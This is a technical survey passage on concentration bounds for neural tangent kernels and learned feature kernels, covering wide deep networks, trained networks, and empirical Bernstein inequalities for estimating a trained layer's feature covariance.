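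Terjék and González-Sánchez prove a concentration bound for the NTK of such networks, for activation functions of the form as + b|s|. This family includes ReLU (a = b = 1/2) and the absolute value (a = 0, b = 1). Hidden layer ℓ has ℓ²m neurons, so m is the width of the first hidden layer only. For n unit-length inputs, no two of them parallel, and a single output, the operator norm of the error in the NTK matrix, divided by n, is at most of order

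κ² [1/Δ² + L(1 + ln L)] √(ln(nL) ln(m)/m),

where L counts the layers of weights, κ = (|a| + |b|)/√(a² + b²) and Δ = b²/(a² + b²). The probability is at least 1 − O(1/m). This failure probability is much weaker than the exponentially small ones for a single layer, and neither it nor the error bound has an explicit constant, so the theorem gives a growth rate but no actual width.

Relative to the kernel's size, the error grows with depth only like ln L, because at the edge of chaos the NTK of a unit-length input with itself is L. The number of inputs also enters only through a logarithm, partly because the matrix is divided by n. To resolve the smallest eigenvalue λ of the undivided matrix, the error must be below λ/n, so the required m grows like n²/λ², as it did for the entrywise bounds on two-layer networks.

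The widths grow quadratically with depth because of the cosines between activation vectors. At the edge of chaos, the distance between the activation vectors of any two inputs, after scaling both to unit length, shrinks with depth ℓ like 1/ℓ, so its inverse grows by a roughly constant amount per layer. A layer of width m_ℓ makes a relative error of order 1/√m_ℓ in this distance, and hence an absolute error of order ℓ/√m_ℓ in the inverse. For that error to stay a fixed small fraction of the increase per layer, m_ℓ has to grow like ℓ².

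Terjék and González-Sánchez tested this on networks with 32 layers and absolute-value activations, using 1,000 random pairs of handwritten digits and new weights for each pair. When the widths grew quadratically, the error of the inverse distance was of the same order in every layer. The error grew linearly with depth when the widths grew linearly, and quadratically when the widths were constant. Terjék and González-Sánchez argue that quadratic growth is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate approximation of the infinite-width limit. The widths quickly become large, since a network with 1,000 neurons in its first hidden layer needs 81,000 in its ninth. A network of fixed depth could presumably use the largest of these widths in every layer, so the pattern mainly shows that earlier layers can be narrower.

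The bound is also smaller for the absolute value than for ReLU. The absolute value has κ² = 1 and Δ = 1, while ReLU has κ² = 2 and Δ = 1/2, so the first term in the bound is eight times as large for ReLU and the second is twice as large. The factor of eight is somewhat misleading, because the cosines of different inputs approach 1 faster with absolute-value activations, which leaves smaller differences between kernel values to resolve. In deep layers, 1 − ρ is proportional to 1/Δ², so if we measure the error in ρ relative to 1 − ρ, only the factor of two from κ² remains.

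These are ratios of upper bounds, but the exact calculation for K(x, x) also gives a smaller error for the absolute value than for scaled ReLU. With a standard Gaussian input, the squared activation has variance 2 for the absolute value and 5 for scaled ReLU, so the typical errors after ten layers of 4,096 neurons are 7 and 11 percent respectively.

### A bound for every pair of inputs

Terjék and González-Sánchez's theorem covers a fixed list of inputs. For all pairs on the unit sphere at once, the best earlier rate for deep ReLU networks was much slower than 1/√m. The covering argument needs functions that change gradually, but the slope of a ReLU neuron jumps from 0 to 1 where its weighted sum changes sign. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Overparametrized Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, instead counted activation patterns, the lists of which neurons are on. A network with L layers of m neurons has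 2^(mL) conceivable patterns, but the number that actually occur is only polynomial in m. Their bound on the error is of order

C^L/m^(1/6) + √(dL ln(m)/m),

for a width of at least order d² exp(L²). With ten layers and 784 input dimensions, that minimum is about 10⁴⁹ neurons, ignoring constants.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, improved the rate for activation functions that are bounded and have bounded first and second derivatives, such as tanh and the sigmoid. For each layer's contribution to the NTK, the largest error over all pairs on the unit sphere is at most of order

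C^L √(d ln²(m)/m),

where C is at least 1 and depends on the activation function. The probability is at least 1 − L² exp(−C ln² m) − δ, and the width must be at least of order C^L d ln(m/δ). Because the slopes now change gradually, a net of at most (3√m)^d centres can control both the forward and the backward terms.

Halving the error at this rate takes four times as many neurons, compared with 64 times for the m^(−1/6) term. The difference is greater for deep networks, because the required width grows with the square of C^L instead of its sixth power. If C were 1.5 in both bounds, a ten-layer network would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ neurons to reduce the m^(−1/6) term to 0.1, and about 175 billion to reduce the new bound to 0.1.

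The new bound is still vacuous at realistic widths. With d = 784, m = 4,096, the most favourable value of C = 1, and the unspecified leading constant also set to 1, the bound is √(784 × ln²(4,096)/4,096), or about 3.6 at every depth, for a kernel whose values are of order one. The width condition also fails, since it requires about 10,000 neurons at δ = 0.01. The bound falls to 1 at a width of about 105,000 and to 0.1 at about 22 million. The latter width is close to the 16.8 million in the uniform bound for a single bounded layer, so with C = 1 nearly all of the required width comes from covering the whole sphere.

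The true C is larger, although the networks' actual errors may be smaller than it allows. For tanh scaled to have mean square 1, one step of the proof bounds how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bound is the largest slope, 1.59, times the operator norm of the scaled weight matrix, about 2. Over ten layers, this allows a stretch by a factor of about 100,000. The population kernel is far less sensitive. When K(x, x) and K(x′, x′) are both 1, the slope of F lies between 0.93 and 1.18. Even if it were 1.18 in every layer, ten equal errors in the pair's kernel value, one from each layer, would add up to only about 23 times a single-layer error.

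## Trained networks: when neurons are no longer independent

In a deep network at initialisation, the neurons of a layer are independent once we fix the layer below. After training, fixing the layer below no longer makes them independent. Gradient descent moves neuron j in proportion to (f(x) − y)aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x, summed over the training inputs, and the error f(x) − y depends on every neuron in the layer.

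Training makes the neurons dependent because each neuron's weight updates contain the error term, which depends on all the neurons. The shared training data alone would not have this effect: if each neuron's final weights depended only on its own initial weights and the data, the neurons would still be independent for fixed data.

### The effective number of neurons

Suppose that, over repeated training runs, each neuron's product at a given pair of inputs has variance v, and the products of any two neurons have correlation ρ. The variance of the average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so it equals

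(v/m) [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

A network of m correlated neurons has the same variance as one with m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent neurons. This quantity is the *effective number of neurons*. For 10,000 neurons with ρ = 0.01, it is about 99, and it stays below 1/ρ = 100 at any width. For sign features at k = 0, the typical error with these 10,000 neurons is 0.1, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

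Correlations of this size already occur at initialisation. In the earlier example of a second layer fed by 100 ReLU neurons, two neurons in the second layer have a correlation of 0.0094 when we compare an input with itself. However wide that layer is, it is equivalent to at most 106 independent neurons. For a layer of 4,096 neurons to be equivalent to at least 2,048 independent ones, the correlation must be at most 0.00024.

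Estimating ρ takes several training runs, because a shift common to all neurons in one network moves their average but leaves their spread unchanged. For the 10,000 neurons above, the standard error calculated from the spread in a single network would be 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The effective number also doesn't determine the tails of the error. Suppose that all the neurons become identical in one percent of runs and stay independent in the rest. For sign features at k = 0, ρ is again 0.01 and the effective number is 99, but in one percent of runs the error is exactly 1, at any width. With 99 independent neurons, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such an error below 10⁻²¹. If we know only the correlation, we have to use Chebyshev's inequality, which for δ = 0.01 gives a vacuous error bound of 1.005, compared with the 0.033 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent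 neurons.

In the extreme case, every neuron learns the same random direction. For sign features and inputs at 60 degrees, the kernel estimate still averages 0.333 over runs, but in each run it is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise. The correlation between neurons is 1, so a million neurons estimate the kernel no more accurately than one.

Training can also make the neurons' contributions to the output negatively correlated. If every run fits a training label exactly, the contributions at that input add up to the same value in every run, so their sum has zero variance. If every pair of contributions has the same correlation ρ, then ρ = −1/(m − 1), the lowest value possible for m variables.

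### The target for a learned kernel

A concentration bound is centred on an expectation. For a single hidden layer at initialisation, the kernel's mean over random draws of the weights equals the population kernel at every width. After training, the kernel's mean over training runs is no longer the same quantity as its infinite-width limit.

The infinite-width limit depends on how the output scales with width. With the factor 1/√m used so far, each neuron moves less as the layer widens, and in the limit the kernel stays fixed throughout training. If we instead divide the output by m and raise the learning rate to match, each neuron's movement does not shrink with width. This is the *mean-field* scaling, and its counterpart for deep networks is often called μP. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) explain in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* that the neurons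 become independent over the random initialisation in the mean-field limit. The kernel becomes deterministic, but it depends on the training inputs and labels.

In one simple case the limit has an explicit formula. Take a two-layer network without an activation function, train it on unlimited data with uncorrelated input coordinates, and let the label be b·x for a unit vector b. Up to scaling, training changes the kernel from x·x′ to

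x·x′ + χ(b·x)(b·x′), with χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1,

where γ sets the strength of feature learning. For two perpendicular unit inputs, each at 45 degrees to b, the kernel value rises from 0 to 0.21 at γ = 1. If we compared the learned kernel with the population kernel at initialisation, we would count this change as an error, and widening the layer would never reduce it.

We can estimate the mean over training runs without any theory by training several networks and averaging their kernels. The neurons don't need to be matched across networks, because renumbering them leaves the kernel unchanged. However, this mean depends on the width, the training procedure, and whether the runs share their training data.

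The gap between the two targets is a bias. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), Bordelon and Pehlevan used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to calculate the leading corrections for mean-field networks. The mean of a kernel value differs from the infinite-width limit by order 1/m. The value's variance is also of order 1/m, so a single run has a random error of order 1/√m. Averaging over runs shrinks only the random error. If both constants were 1, reducing that error to the size of the bias would take as many runs as the layer has neurons.

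### Training that barely moves the weights

The earliest guarantees for trained networks keep the 1/√m scaling and show that no neuron's weights move far from their initial values. In the earlier two-layer ReLU network, where only the incoming weights train, the expected NTK matrix has smallest eigenvalue λ. If the layer is wide enough, the NTK matrix at initialization has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 3λ/4, and the proof has to show that this eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero during training.

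Suppose no weight vector moves by more than R. A neuron can switch on or off at an input x only if |w·x| was at most R at the start, which has probability at most 0.8R for Gaussian weights. Each entry of the NTK matrix involves two inputs, so it changes by about 1.6R at most, and the operator norm of the change is at most about 1.6nR. To keep this below λ/4, R has to be of order λ/n. The argument works even though training makes the neurons dependent, because only neurons that started close to a boundary can switch. The number of neurons that started that close depends only on the initial weights, so it is a sum of independent terms.

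The other half of the argument bounds how far the neurons move. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2, the training error shrinks exponentially, and the total distance any neuron moves is of order n/(λ√m). Keeping this distance below λ/n requires a width m of order n⁴/λ⁴.

Song and Yang proved this order in 2019, up to logarithms. Simon Du and co-workers had needed a width of order n⁶/λ⁴, because they bounded the change in the matrix by the sum of all n² entries, which requires R to be at most of order λ/n². They also applied Markov's inequality to each entry, so their width grows like a power of 1/δ. Song and Yang used Bernstein's inequality instead, which reduces this to a power of log(1/δ).

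Song and Yang reduced the required width further for favourable data. As before, let α be the largest possible norm of one neuron's deviation from the expected matrix. Suppose also that the inner product of any two different inputs is at most θ/√n in absolute value. The table shows the leading factors for 1,000 perpendicular inputs, for which λ = α = 1/2 and θ = 0.

| Result | Order of the width | Value for 1,000 perpendicular inputs |
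|---|---|---|
| Du and co-workers | n⁶/λ⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Song and Yang, any data | n⁴/λ⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Song and Yang, using α | n³α/λ⁴ | 8 billion |
| Song and Yang, using α and θ | n²α(α + θ²)/λ⁴ | 4 million |

These values leave out constants and logarithms. The log³(n/δ) factor in Song and Yang's widths is by itself about 1,500 at δ = 0.01. Munteanu and colleagues later reached a width of order n² without conditions on the angles between inputs, by initializing the neurons in identical pairs.

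More recent work studies the distribution of the output instead of the kernel. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, train both layers of a two-layer network of width m with a smooth, bounded activation function. At any training time, the distribution of the output at a test input is close to a Gaussian determined by the infinite-width kernels. The squared Wasserstein distance between the two (roughly, the mean squared shift needed to turn one into the other) is of order (log m)/m, even for training times that grow like a power of m.

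The theorem has an explicit width condition, which is rare in this literature. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs of length √d, labels of ±1 and tanh neurons, λ is 0.86 and the condition requires about 2 trillion neurons. The theorem therefore does not apply at ordinary widths, even though its rate of log m/m looks usable there.

Real networks often have a width closer to n than to n². Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, study this case with the 1/√m scaling. They replace gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which draws the weights at random from their probability distribution given the data. When the network fits the labels exactly, the mean kernel value for inputs i and k is

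K(xᵢ, xₖ)(1 − 1/m) + c·yᵢyₖ/m,

where c is a constant of order one. With n = m = 1,000, labels of ±1 and c = 1, each entry shifts by about 0.001, far less than the ordinary sampling error of around 0.03. But all the shifts yᵢyₖ/m line up, and the matrix they form has an operator norm of n/m = 1. Corti and colleagues detect this change in the distance between the average activation vectors of two classes, which moves by a finite amount even though no single kernel value does.

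The small-movement results thus show that the learned kernel is close to a known kernel, the population kernel at initialisation, but only for layers that have learned almost no new features.

### New randomness at each stage

Another approach lets the features change substantially but draws new random weights after each stage of learning. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) builds a network one layer at a time without backpropagation. Let z(x) be the vector of current features for an input x with label y. The procedure averages the matrix y·z(x)z(x)ᵀ over the training data and keeps the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, plus the direction in which z correlates best with the labels. Projecting z(x) onto these directions gives a lower-dimensional vector g(x). Each neuron in the next layer computes σ(r·g(x)) with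 a newly drawn random weight vector r.

All the learning is in g. Once we fix g, the new neurons are independent draws, and their kernel has the expectation

E[σ(r·g(x)) σ(r·g(x′))],

taken over r alone. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds apply as they did at initialisation, although the kernel now depends on the labels. A uniform bound also becomes cheaper, because the new layer's input has k + 1 dimensions instead of d.

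The vector g depends on the random weights of the earlier layers, so errors from those layers pass through it to later ones. Dandi and colleagues prove that the selected features converge to their infinite-width versions if the relevant eigenvalues are well separated, but they do not state a rate. By standard perturbation theory, a small error in a matrix rotates an eigenvector by roughly the size of the error divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue. If that gap is a tenth of the leading eigenvalue, a relative error in the matrix can grow tenfold in the selected feature, and offsetting this requires a hundred times the width.

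Dandi and colleagues present the procedure as a simplified model of gradient descent from very small initial weights. For a short time during such training, a layer's weights are approximately its random initial weights multiplied by a matrix computed from the data, so each neuron's weights depend only on the data and its own initial weights. In their tests on photographs of animals and vehicles, the procedure had a lower test error than layerwise gradient descent when there were few training images and few steps.

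*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses actual gradient descent, but in two stages. The target is a polynomial of a few hidden directions in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The first stage trains the incoming weights, which start very small, for T steps on one data set. The algorithm then redraws all the biases at random and trains the outgoing weights on an independent data set. Conditional on the outcome of the first stage, the second is a random features problem.

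During the first stage the network's output stays close to zero, so f(x) − y is approximately −y and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each step multiplies every weight vector by the same d by d matrix, an average of xxᵀ over the data weighted by a function of the labels. The neurons therefore stay independent given the data, except that Zhang and colleagues start them in identical pairs with opposite outgoing weights to make the initial output exactly zero. Until the algorithm redraws the biases, m neurons count as only m/2 independent ones.

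Repeated multiplication by a matrix turns every vector towards the matrix's leading eigenvector. If the first stage runs too long, all the neurons collapse onto one direction, and the network misses the parts of the target that depend on other directions. Whether that direction is random depends on the target. For x₁² + x₂²/2 it is close to the first coordinate axis in every run, so the learned kernel has very low rank but is reproducible. For x₁² + x₂² neither coordinate direction dominates, and the random sample determines which combination of the two the neurons collapse onto. Runs on the same data would then agree, but runs on new data would give different kernels at any width, as in the extreme case above.

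Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse by stopping after about √(ln d/ln κ) steps, where κ is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest hidden signal. In the most favourable case, the test error is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n, but the factor in front is very large. For a quadratic target with κ = 2 in 1,000 dimensions, their guarantee requires a width of about 3 × 10²⁹, leaving out constants. In their simulations, networks with four neurons and a standard optimiser learned the target x₁² + x₂²/2.

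### Coupling each neuron to an independent copy

The remaining approach shows that neurons influence each other only weakly. In the infinite-width limit of the mean-field scaling, the network's output at each time is deterministic, so a neuron's path depends only on its starting point. Each neuron in a finite network is given an imaginary copy that starts from the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network. The copies don't affect one another, so they remain independent throughout training. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies to the copies' kernel, whose expectation at each time is the infinite-width learned kernel.

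We then need to know how far the real neurons are from their copies. If the features are bounded by B and have slope at most L, replacing the copies with the real neurons changes the kernel at a pair of unit-length inputs by at most 2BL times the average distance between a neuron and its copy. When this distance goes to zero as the width grows, the neurons keep their initial independence, a property probabilists call *propagation of chaos*.

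Each neuron starts at the same point as its copy. The finite network's output differs from the infinite network's by a sampling error of order 1/√m, which pushes the neurons off their copies' paths. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) give an equation for these displacements in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. A neuron's displacement can grow, depending on how the loss curves around it. The displacements of all the neurons also change the output, and this feedback tends to damp them.

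The traditional proof ignores the damping and assumes growth at the largest possible rate C everywhere. If the sampling error is at most ε, this gives a distance of at most

(ε/C)(exp(Ct) − 1)

at time t, a result known as Grönwall's inequality. With C = 1, the bound is 1.7ε at time 1, 147ε at time 5 and about 22,000ε at time 10. Since ε falls only like 1/√m, extending training from time 5 to time 10 multiplies the required width by about 22,000. Problems in high dimension often need a training time that grows like a power of d, and the width then grows exponentially in that power.

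Glasgow and colleagues obtain a width that is polynomial in d and the training time. Their targets are built from a few "teacher" neurons, and their main example is a single teacher whose activation function is a polynomial with no Hermite terms below degree k*. When k* is at least 4, training starts very slowly because a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to the teacher's. The training time is of order d^((k*−2)/2).

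The slow start helps because a displacement grows only as much as the speed does. When two points follow the same path with a fixed delay, the distance between them grows and shrinks with their speed. In this example the speed is proportional to the (k* − 1)th power of the cosine between the neuron and the teacher, which starts near 1/√d. The total amplification is therefore of order d^((k*−1)/2). For k* = 4 and d = 32 this is about 180, while exponential growth at rate 1 for 32 units of time would give 8 × 10¹³.

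This argument covers only one neuron at a time. A neuron could amplify an error and pass it through the output to another neuron, which could amplify it again, and repeated exchanges could still make the error grow exponentially. To rule this out, Glasgow and colleagues assume that displacing one neuron has, on average, an influence of at most order 1/T on the others, where T is the total training time. Neurons near a teacher violate this condition, so for them the proof uses the damping and requires the loss to curve upwards around each teacher. The proof also requires a symmetry condition on the teachers. Glasgow and colleagues verify these conditions for the single-teacher example and doubt that every one is necessary.

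The resulting theorem requires a width of d^(13k*), which is about 10⁷⁸ neurons for k* = 4 and d = 32. If C were 1 and training took d units of time, the exponential bound would require a width of order exp(2d), or 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 32. With k* = 4, the polynomial width would be smaller only above about 126 dimensions. The theorem shows that the required width does not grow exponentially with dimension, but that width is too large for the theorem to apply to any existing network.

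*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) removes the dependence on training time for networks that learn fast enough. The forces that amplify a displacement are proportional to the network's error, so they shrink as the infinite-width network fits the target. If Lₜ is the excess squared loss of the infinite-width network at time t, the exponent in the bound contains the integral of √Lₜ over all time instead of t. For example, if Lₜ = 1/(1 + t)⁴, this integral is 1.

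The integral is finite if the loss falls faster than 1/t². If the integral also grows no faster than log d and Lₜ falls like 1/t^c, the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs is at most a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)). When c is 6 or more, halving the typical difference takes four times as many neurons, the same as with independent sampling. When c is 3, it takes sixteen times as many. The theorem doesn't require added noise or any assumption about the shape of the loss near its minimum, and it also covers finite training data and finite step sizes. In several synthetic examples, Glasgow and Bruna found that the loss fell fast enough when the target was sufficiently smooth.

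However, their bound applies to the output, and two networks can have the same outputs but different kernels. Bounding the difference between kernels still requires a bound on the average distance between neurons and their copies, which the 2025 theorem provides.

### Measured variation across widths and seeds

If neurons affect each other only through an average over the whole layer, one neuron's influence on another is of order 1/m, and so is the resulting correlation ρ. The term (m − 1)ρ then approaches a constant, so the variance of the learned kernel still falls like 1/m, but with a different constant than for independent neurons.

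Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this on two-layer tanh networks trained on a single input, with 1,000 random seeds at a width of 256. The mean squared deviation from the infinite-width limit fell like 1/m for both the NTK and the predictions. The variance of the NTK across seeds rose early in training and then dropped to a lower value. Stronger feature learning reduced this variance, even though it increased the variance of individual neurons' contributions. This suggests that ρ in the formula for the effective number is negative, so averaging over the trained neurons reduced the variance more than averaging over the same number of independent ones would have.

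The constant also depends on the task and the depth. In two-layer linear networks with uncorrelated training inputs, the variance of the predictions, summed over n inputs, is of order n/m, so the leading-order theory breaks down when n becomes comparable to m. In linear networks of depth four, kernel variance accumulates from layer to layer, and feature learning widens the differences between layers. However, the final variance relative to the squared mean of the kernel falls as feature learning becomes stronger.

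For a more realistic case, they trained convolutional networks of depth six on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with eight seeds per width. Narrow networks learned more slowly, and averaging the outputs of the eight networks did not remove the delay. The loss of speed was proportional to 1/m in wide networks and departed from this rule below about 100 channels. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the delay to a shift in the mean NTK, which is a bias in the sense used above. (Eight seeds are enough to see such a shift but give only a rough variance. For a single, roughly Gaussian quantity, the standard error of the estimated variance is about half of the variance itself.)

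In the broadest comparison, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, 2023) trained image classifiers and language models of many widths in the μP scaling. They looked for the width beyond which the loss curves practically coincide.

| Task | Training | Width at which loss curves agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | one pass | 128 |
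| ImageNet photographs | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text prediction | one pass | about 4,000 |

Here width means the number of channels in image networks and the length of the vector that represents each token in language models. On the two harder tasks, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind; the wider the network, the later it fell behind. The width needed to match the infinite-width limit therefore grows with training time, as it does in the coupling bounds, but the measured widths are far smaller than those in the theorems.

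Losses can agree even when the kernel is inaccurate. In a layer of 128 independent sign neurons, a kernel value at k = 0 has a typical error of 0.09, and Hoeffding's bound on the error is 0.29 at a failure probability of one percent.

Vyas and colleagues also compared the learned kernels, averaging those of eight ResNet-18 image classifiers at each width. The averages looked much the same across widths. The distribution of the neurons' weighted sums moved away from a Gaussian during training, but in the same way at every width. They measured the similarity between kernels with centred kernel alignment, the cosine between two kernel matrices after centring, and the alignment with the widest network approached 1 as width increased.

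Two matrices scaled to the same Frobenius norm can have an alignment of 0.99 and still differ by 14 percent of that norm, and the alignment does not show which pairs of inputs account for the difference. The widest network also only approximates the infinite-width limit. If the bias is proportional to 1/m, a network of half the maximum width appears to have only half of its true bias when compared with the widest one.

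The variance of the outputs over seeds was inversely proportional to width, in line with the theory. But in narrow networks the bias hurt performance much more than the variance did, and one wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones. The bias can matter more even though it is of order 1/m and the random error is of order 1/√m, because both add a term of order 1/m to the expected squared loss (for the bias, this holds as long as the network has not yet fitted the data). Which term is larger then depends on the constants, and the bias was larger on harder tasks.

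All of these runs used new data throughout or made only a few passes over the data. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the training loss still differed between widths and between seeds, even in the widest networks they tried. On test images, both differences shrank towards zero.

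## Measuring a trained network from sampled inputs and neurons

The results on training compare a network with the others that the same procedure could have produced. We can also ask a simpler question about a single trained network. Its weights are constants, so the dependence that training created among its neurons no longer matters. The randomness comes from which inputs we feed in and which neurons we record, and we can make both choices independently.

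### Averaging over fresh inputs

Let h(x) be the vector of the layer's m activations on an input x. The *feature covariance matrix* is

C = E[h(x)h(x)ᵀ],

where the expectation runs over the input distribution. (We do not subtract the mean activations.) Entry (j, k) is the average product of neurons j and k. The nonzero eigenvalues of C are m times those of the layer's kernel over the input distribution, so C shows how many directions the layer uses and how well ridge regression on its features can work.

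With n fresh inputs, the estimate of C is the average of the n outer products h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ. This is the same kind of average as the empirical kernel matrix with the roles of inputs and neurons exchanged, so matrix Bernstein applies. Let R be the largest squared length that h(x) can have, divided by the largest eigenvalue of C. With

n = 2R ln(2m)/ε²

inputs, the expected operator norm of the error is at most ε + ε²/3 times the largest eigenvalue. At a width of 4,096, an expected relative error of about 10 percent takes 18,000 inputs if R is 10, and 7.4 million if R is 4,096.

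If all activation vectors have the same length, as they do after RMSNorm without gains, R is the intrinsic dimension of C. It reaches 4,096 when the neurons are uncorrelated and equally active, and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. For example, if a massive, nearly constant activation holds 99 percent of the squared length, about 1,800 inputs are enough, but the permitted error is then ten times the sum of all the other eigenvalues. We would have to remove that coordinate first to learn anything about the other neurons.

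A single outlying input can greatly increase the number of inputs the guarantee requires. Suppose R is 10 for ordinary inputs, but one input in a million produces an activation vector ten times as long. R then rises to 1,000, and the required number of inputs rises from 18,000 to 1.8 million. Yet this input adds only 0.1 percent of the largest eigenvalue to C, and 98 percent of samples of 18,000 inputs do not contain it. When a sample does contain it, the added error is only about 5.6 percent of that eigenvalue.

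We can't take R from the sample either, because inputs outside the sample may have longer vectors than any of the 18,000 we measured. The limit has to come from the architecture, such as a normalisation layer. Alternatively, we can fix a maximum length in advance and restrict the target to inputs that don't exceed it. If none of the 18,000 inputs exceeds that length, then with 99 percent confidence fewer than 0.026 percent of all inputs do.

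### Why training inputs do not qualify

The inputs must be independent draws given the weights, which rules out the training inputs because the weights depend on them. For example, suppose we train a linear neuron on 1,000 standard Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels of ±1. One gradient step from zero points its weight vector in the direction Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. If we scale this vector to unit length, the neuron's mean squared activation is 1 on fresh inputs but about 2 on the training inputs, because each training input contributed to the weights. This difference is much larger than the standard error with 1,000 fresh inputs, which is 4.5 percent.

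A validation set used to pick the best of 100 saved checkpoints is a milder case. As long as the validation data did not influence the checkpoints, a union bound covers all 100. For R = 10 and a failure probability of one percent, the union bound raises the required number of inputs from 28,000 to 38,000.

Fresh inputs can also depend on one another, as neighbouring words in a text do. *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2025) handles this by cutting the sequence into blocks and treating alternate blocks as nearly independent. The failure probability grows by a term for the dependence that remains between those alternate blocks. A million consecutive tokens in blocks of 500 form two interleaved sets of 1,000 blocks, so the bound behaves like one for 1,000 independent observations.

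### Sampling neurons from one layer

Suppose we fix the inputs and record s of the layer's m neurons, chosen at random. In practice we record each neuron at most once, so each draw depends on the earlier ones. If we sampled with replacement, the draws would be independent and the scalar bounds would apply directly.

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds hold unchanged despite this dependence. Hoeffding's 1963 paper shows that, for any continuous convex function f, the expected value of f at the sum of a sample drawn without replacement is at most its expected value at the sum of a sample of the same size drawn with replacement. The exponential is convex, so sampling without replacement cannot increase the exponential moment used to derive both bounds.

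These bounds do not use the layer's finite size. If we record all 4,096 neurons of a layer, the sampling error is zero, but Hoeffding's bound for sign neurons is still 0.051 at a one percent failure probability. In 1974 Robert Serfling improved the bound by dividing the exponent by 1 − (s − 1)/m. For an error of 0.1 in this layer, the required sample falls from 1,060 neurons to 843. For an error of 0.01, it falls from 106,000, far more than the layer has, to 3,945.

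These bounds apply to estimates of one trained network's learned kernel, so they do not cover variation between training runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 correlated sign neurons, recording a random half of them gives one run's kernel value with a typical error of 0.01, but that value typically varies by 0.1 from run to run.

The selection also has to be random. In a fully connected hidden layer, the order of the neurons is arbitrary if they all start from the same distribution and follow the same update rule, so the first 1,000 neurons are as good as a random 1,000. An electrode array doesn't take a random sample, because it records cells that lie near one another.

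### Measuring the variance as well

For a trained layer we usually don't know the variance that Bernstein's inequality requires. *Empirical Bernstein bounds* use the variance measured in the sample instead. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, start from a scalar version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009. For n independent variables between 0 and 1 with a common mean and a sample variance of v̂, the average exceeds the mean by at least

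√(2v̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at most δ. The proof combines Bernstein's inequality with a bound on how far the sample standard deviation can fall below the true one, and allows each of them half of the failure probability.

For 4,096 independent sign neurons and a pair with k = 0.99, this gives a two-sided error bound of about 0.0145 at one percent failure probability. Bernstein's bound with the true variance gives 0.0081 and Hoeffding's gives 0.051, so using the measured variance keeps most of Bernstein's advantage over Hoeffding's bound.

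Wang and Ramdas extend the method to matrices. Half of the squared difference between two independent observations has the matrix variance as its expectation, so they group the observations in pairs and average these terms to get an estimate V̂. Let the observations be m by m matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and write ℓ = ln(nm/((n − 1)δ)). The largest eigenvalue of the error then reaches

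√(2‖V̂‖ℓ/n) + ℓ/(3n) + 2.29 √(ℓ ln(2nm/δ))/n

with probability at most δ. They allow the variance estimate a failure probability of only δ/n, which is why the first term approaches the one in matrix Bernstein as n grows, constants included. The third term pays for this.

We can apply the bound to the feature covariance matrix by dividing each outer product by the largest possible squared length. The table gives the number of inputs needed for a relative error of 10 percent with 99 percent probability, with and without the outlying input described above. We assume a width of 4,096, ordinary activation vectors of equal length, and a measured variance equal to the true one.

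| Information used | R = 10, no outlier | One outlier per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest length only | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| Largest length and true variance | 25,000 | 97,000 |
| Largest length and measured variance | 33,000 | 620,000 |

Without the outlier, measuring the variance has no benefit, because the lengths already determine it almost exactly. The outlier multiplies the largest squared length by 100 but barely changes the variance, so measuring the variance then reduces the required number of inputs by a factor of more than four. The rest of the requirement comes from the terms that shrink like 1/n, which still depend on the largest length.

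Wang and Ramdas also prove a bound that needs no separate variance estimate. They predict each observation from the earlier ones and put the squared prediction errors directly into the exponent. The bound holds for all sample sizes at once, so we can add inputs in batches and stop as soon as the bound is small enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary bound for a fixed sample size.

Both results contain the logarithm of the matrix size. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators*, replace the size with the intrinsic dimension of the matrix variance. In the example without an outlier, the matrix size is 4,096 and the intrinsic dimension is between 10 and 11, so the logarithm falls from 13.6 to about 7.7 and the main term requires over 40 percent fewer inputs. The intrinsic dimension is also unknown,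 and they have to estimate the trace of the variance and the variance of the variance estimate. These estimates add error, and Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that the second bound of Wang and Ramdas can be tighter for small samples.

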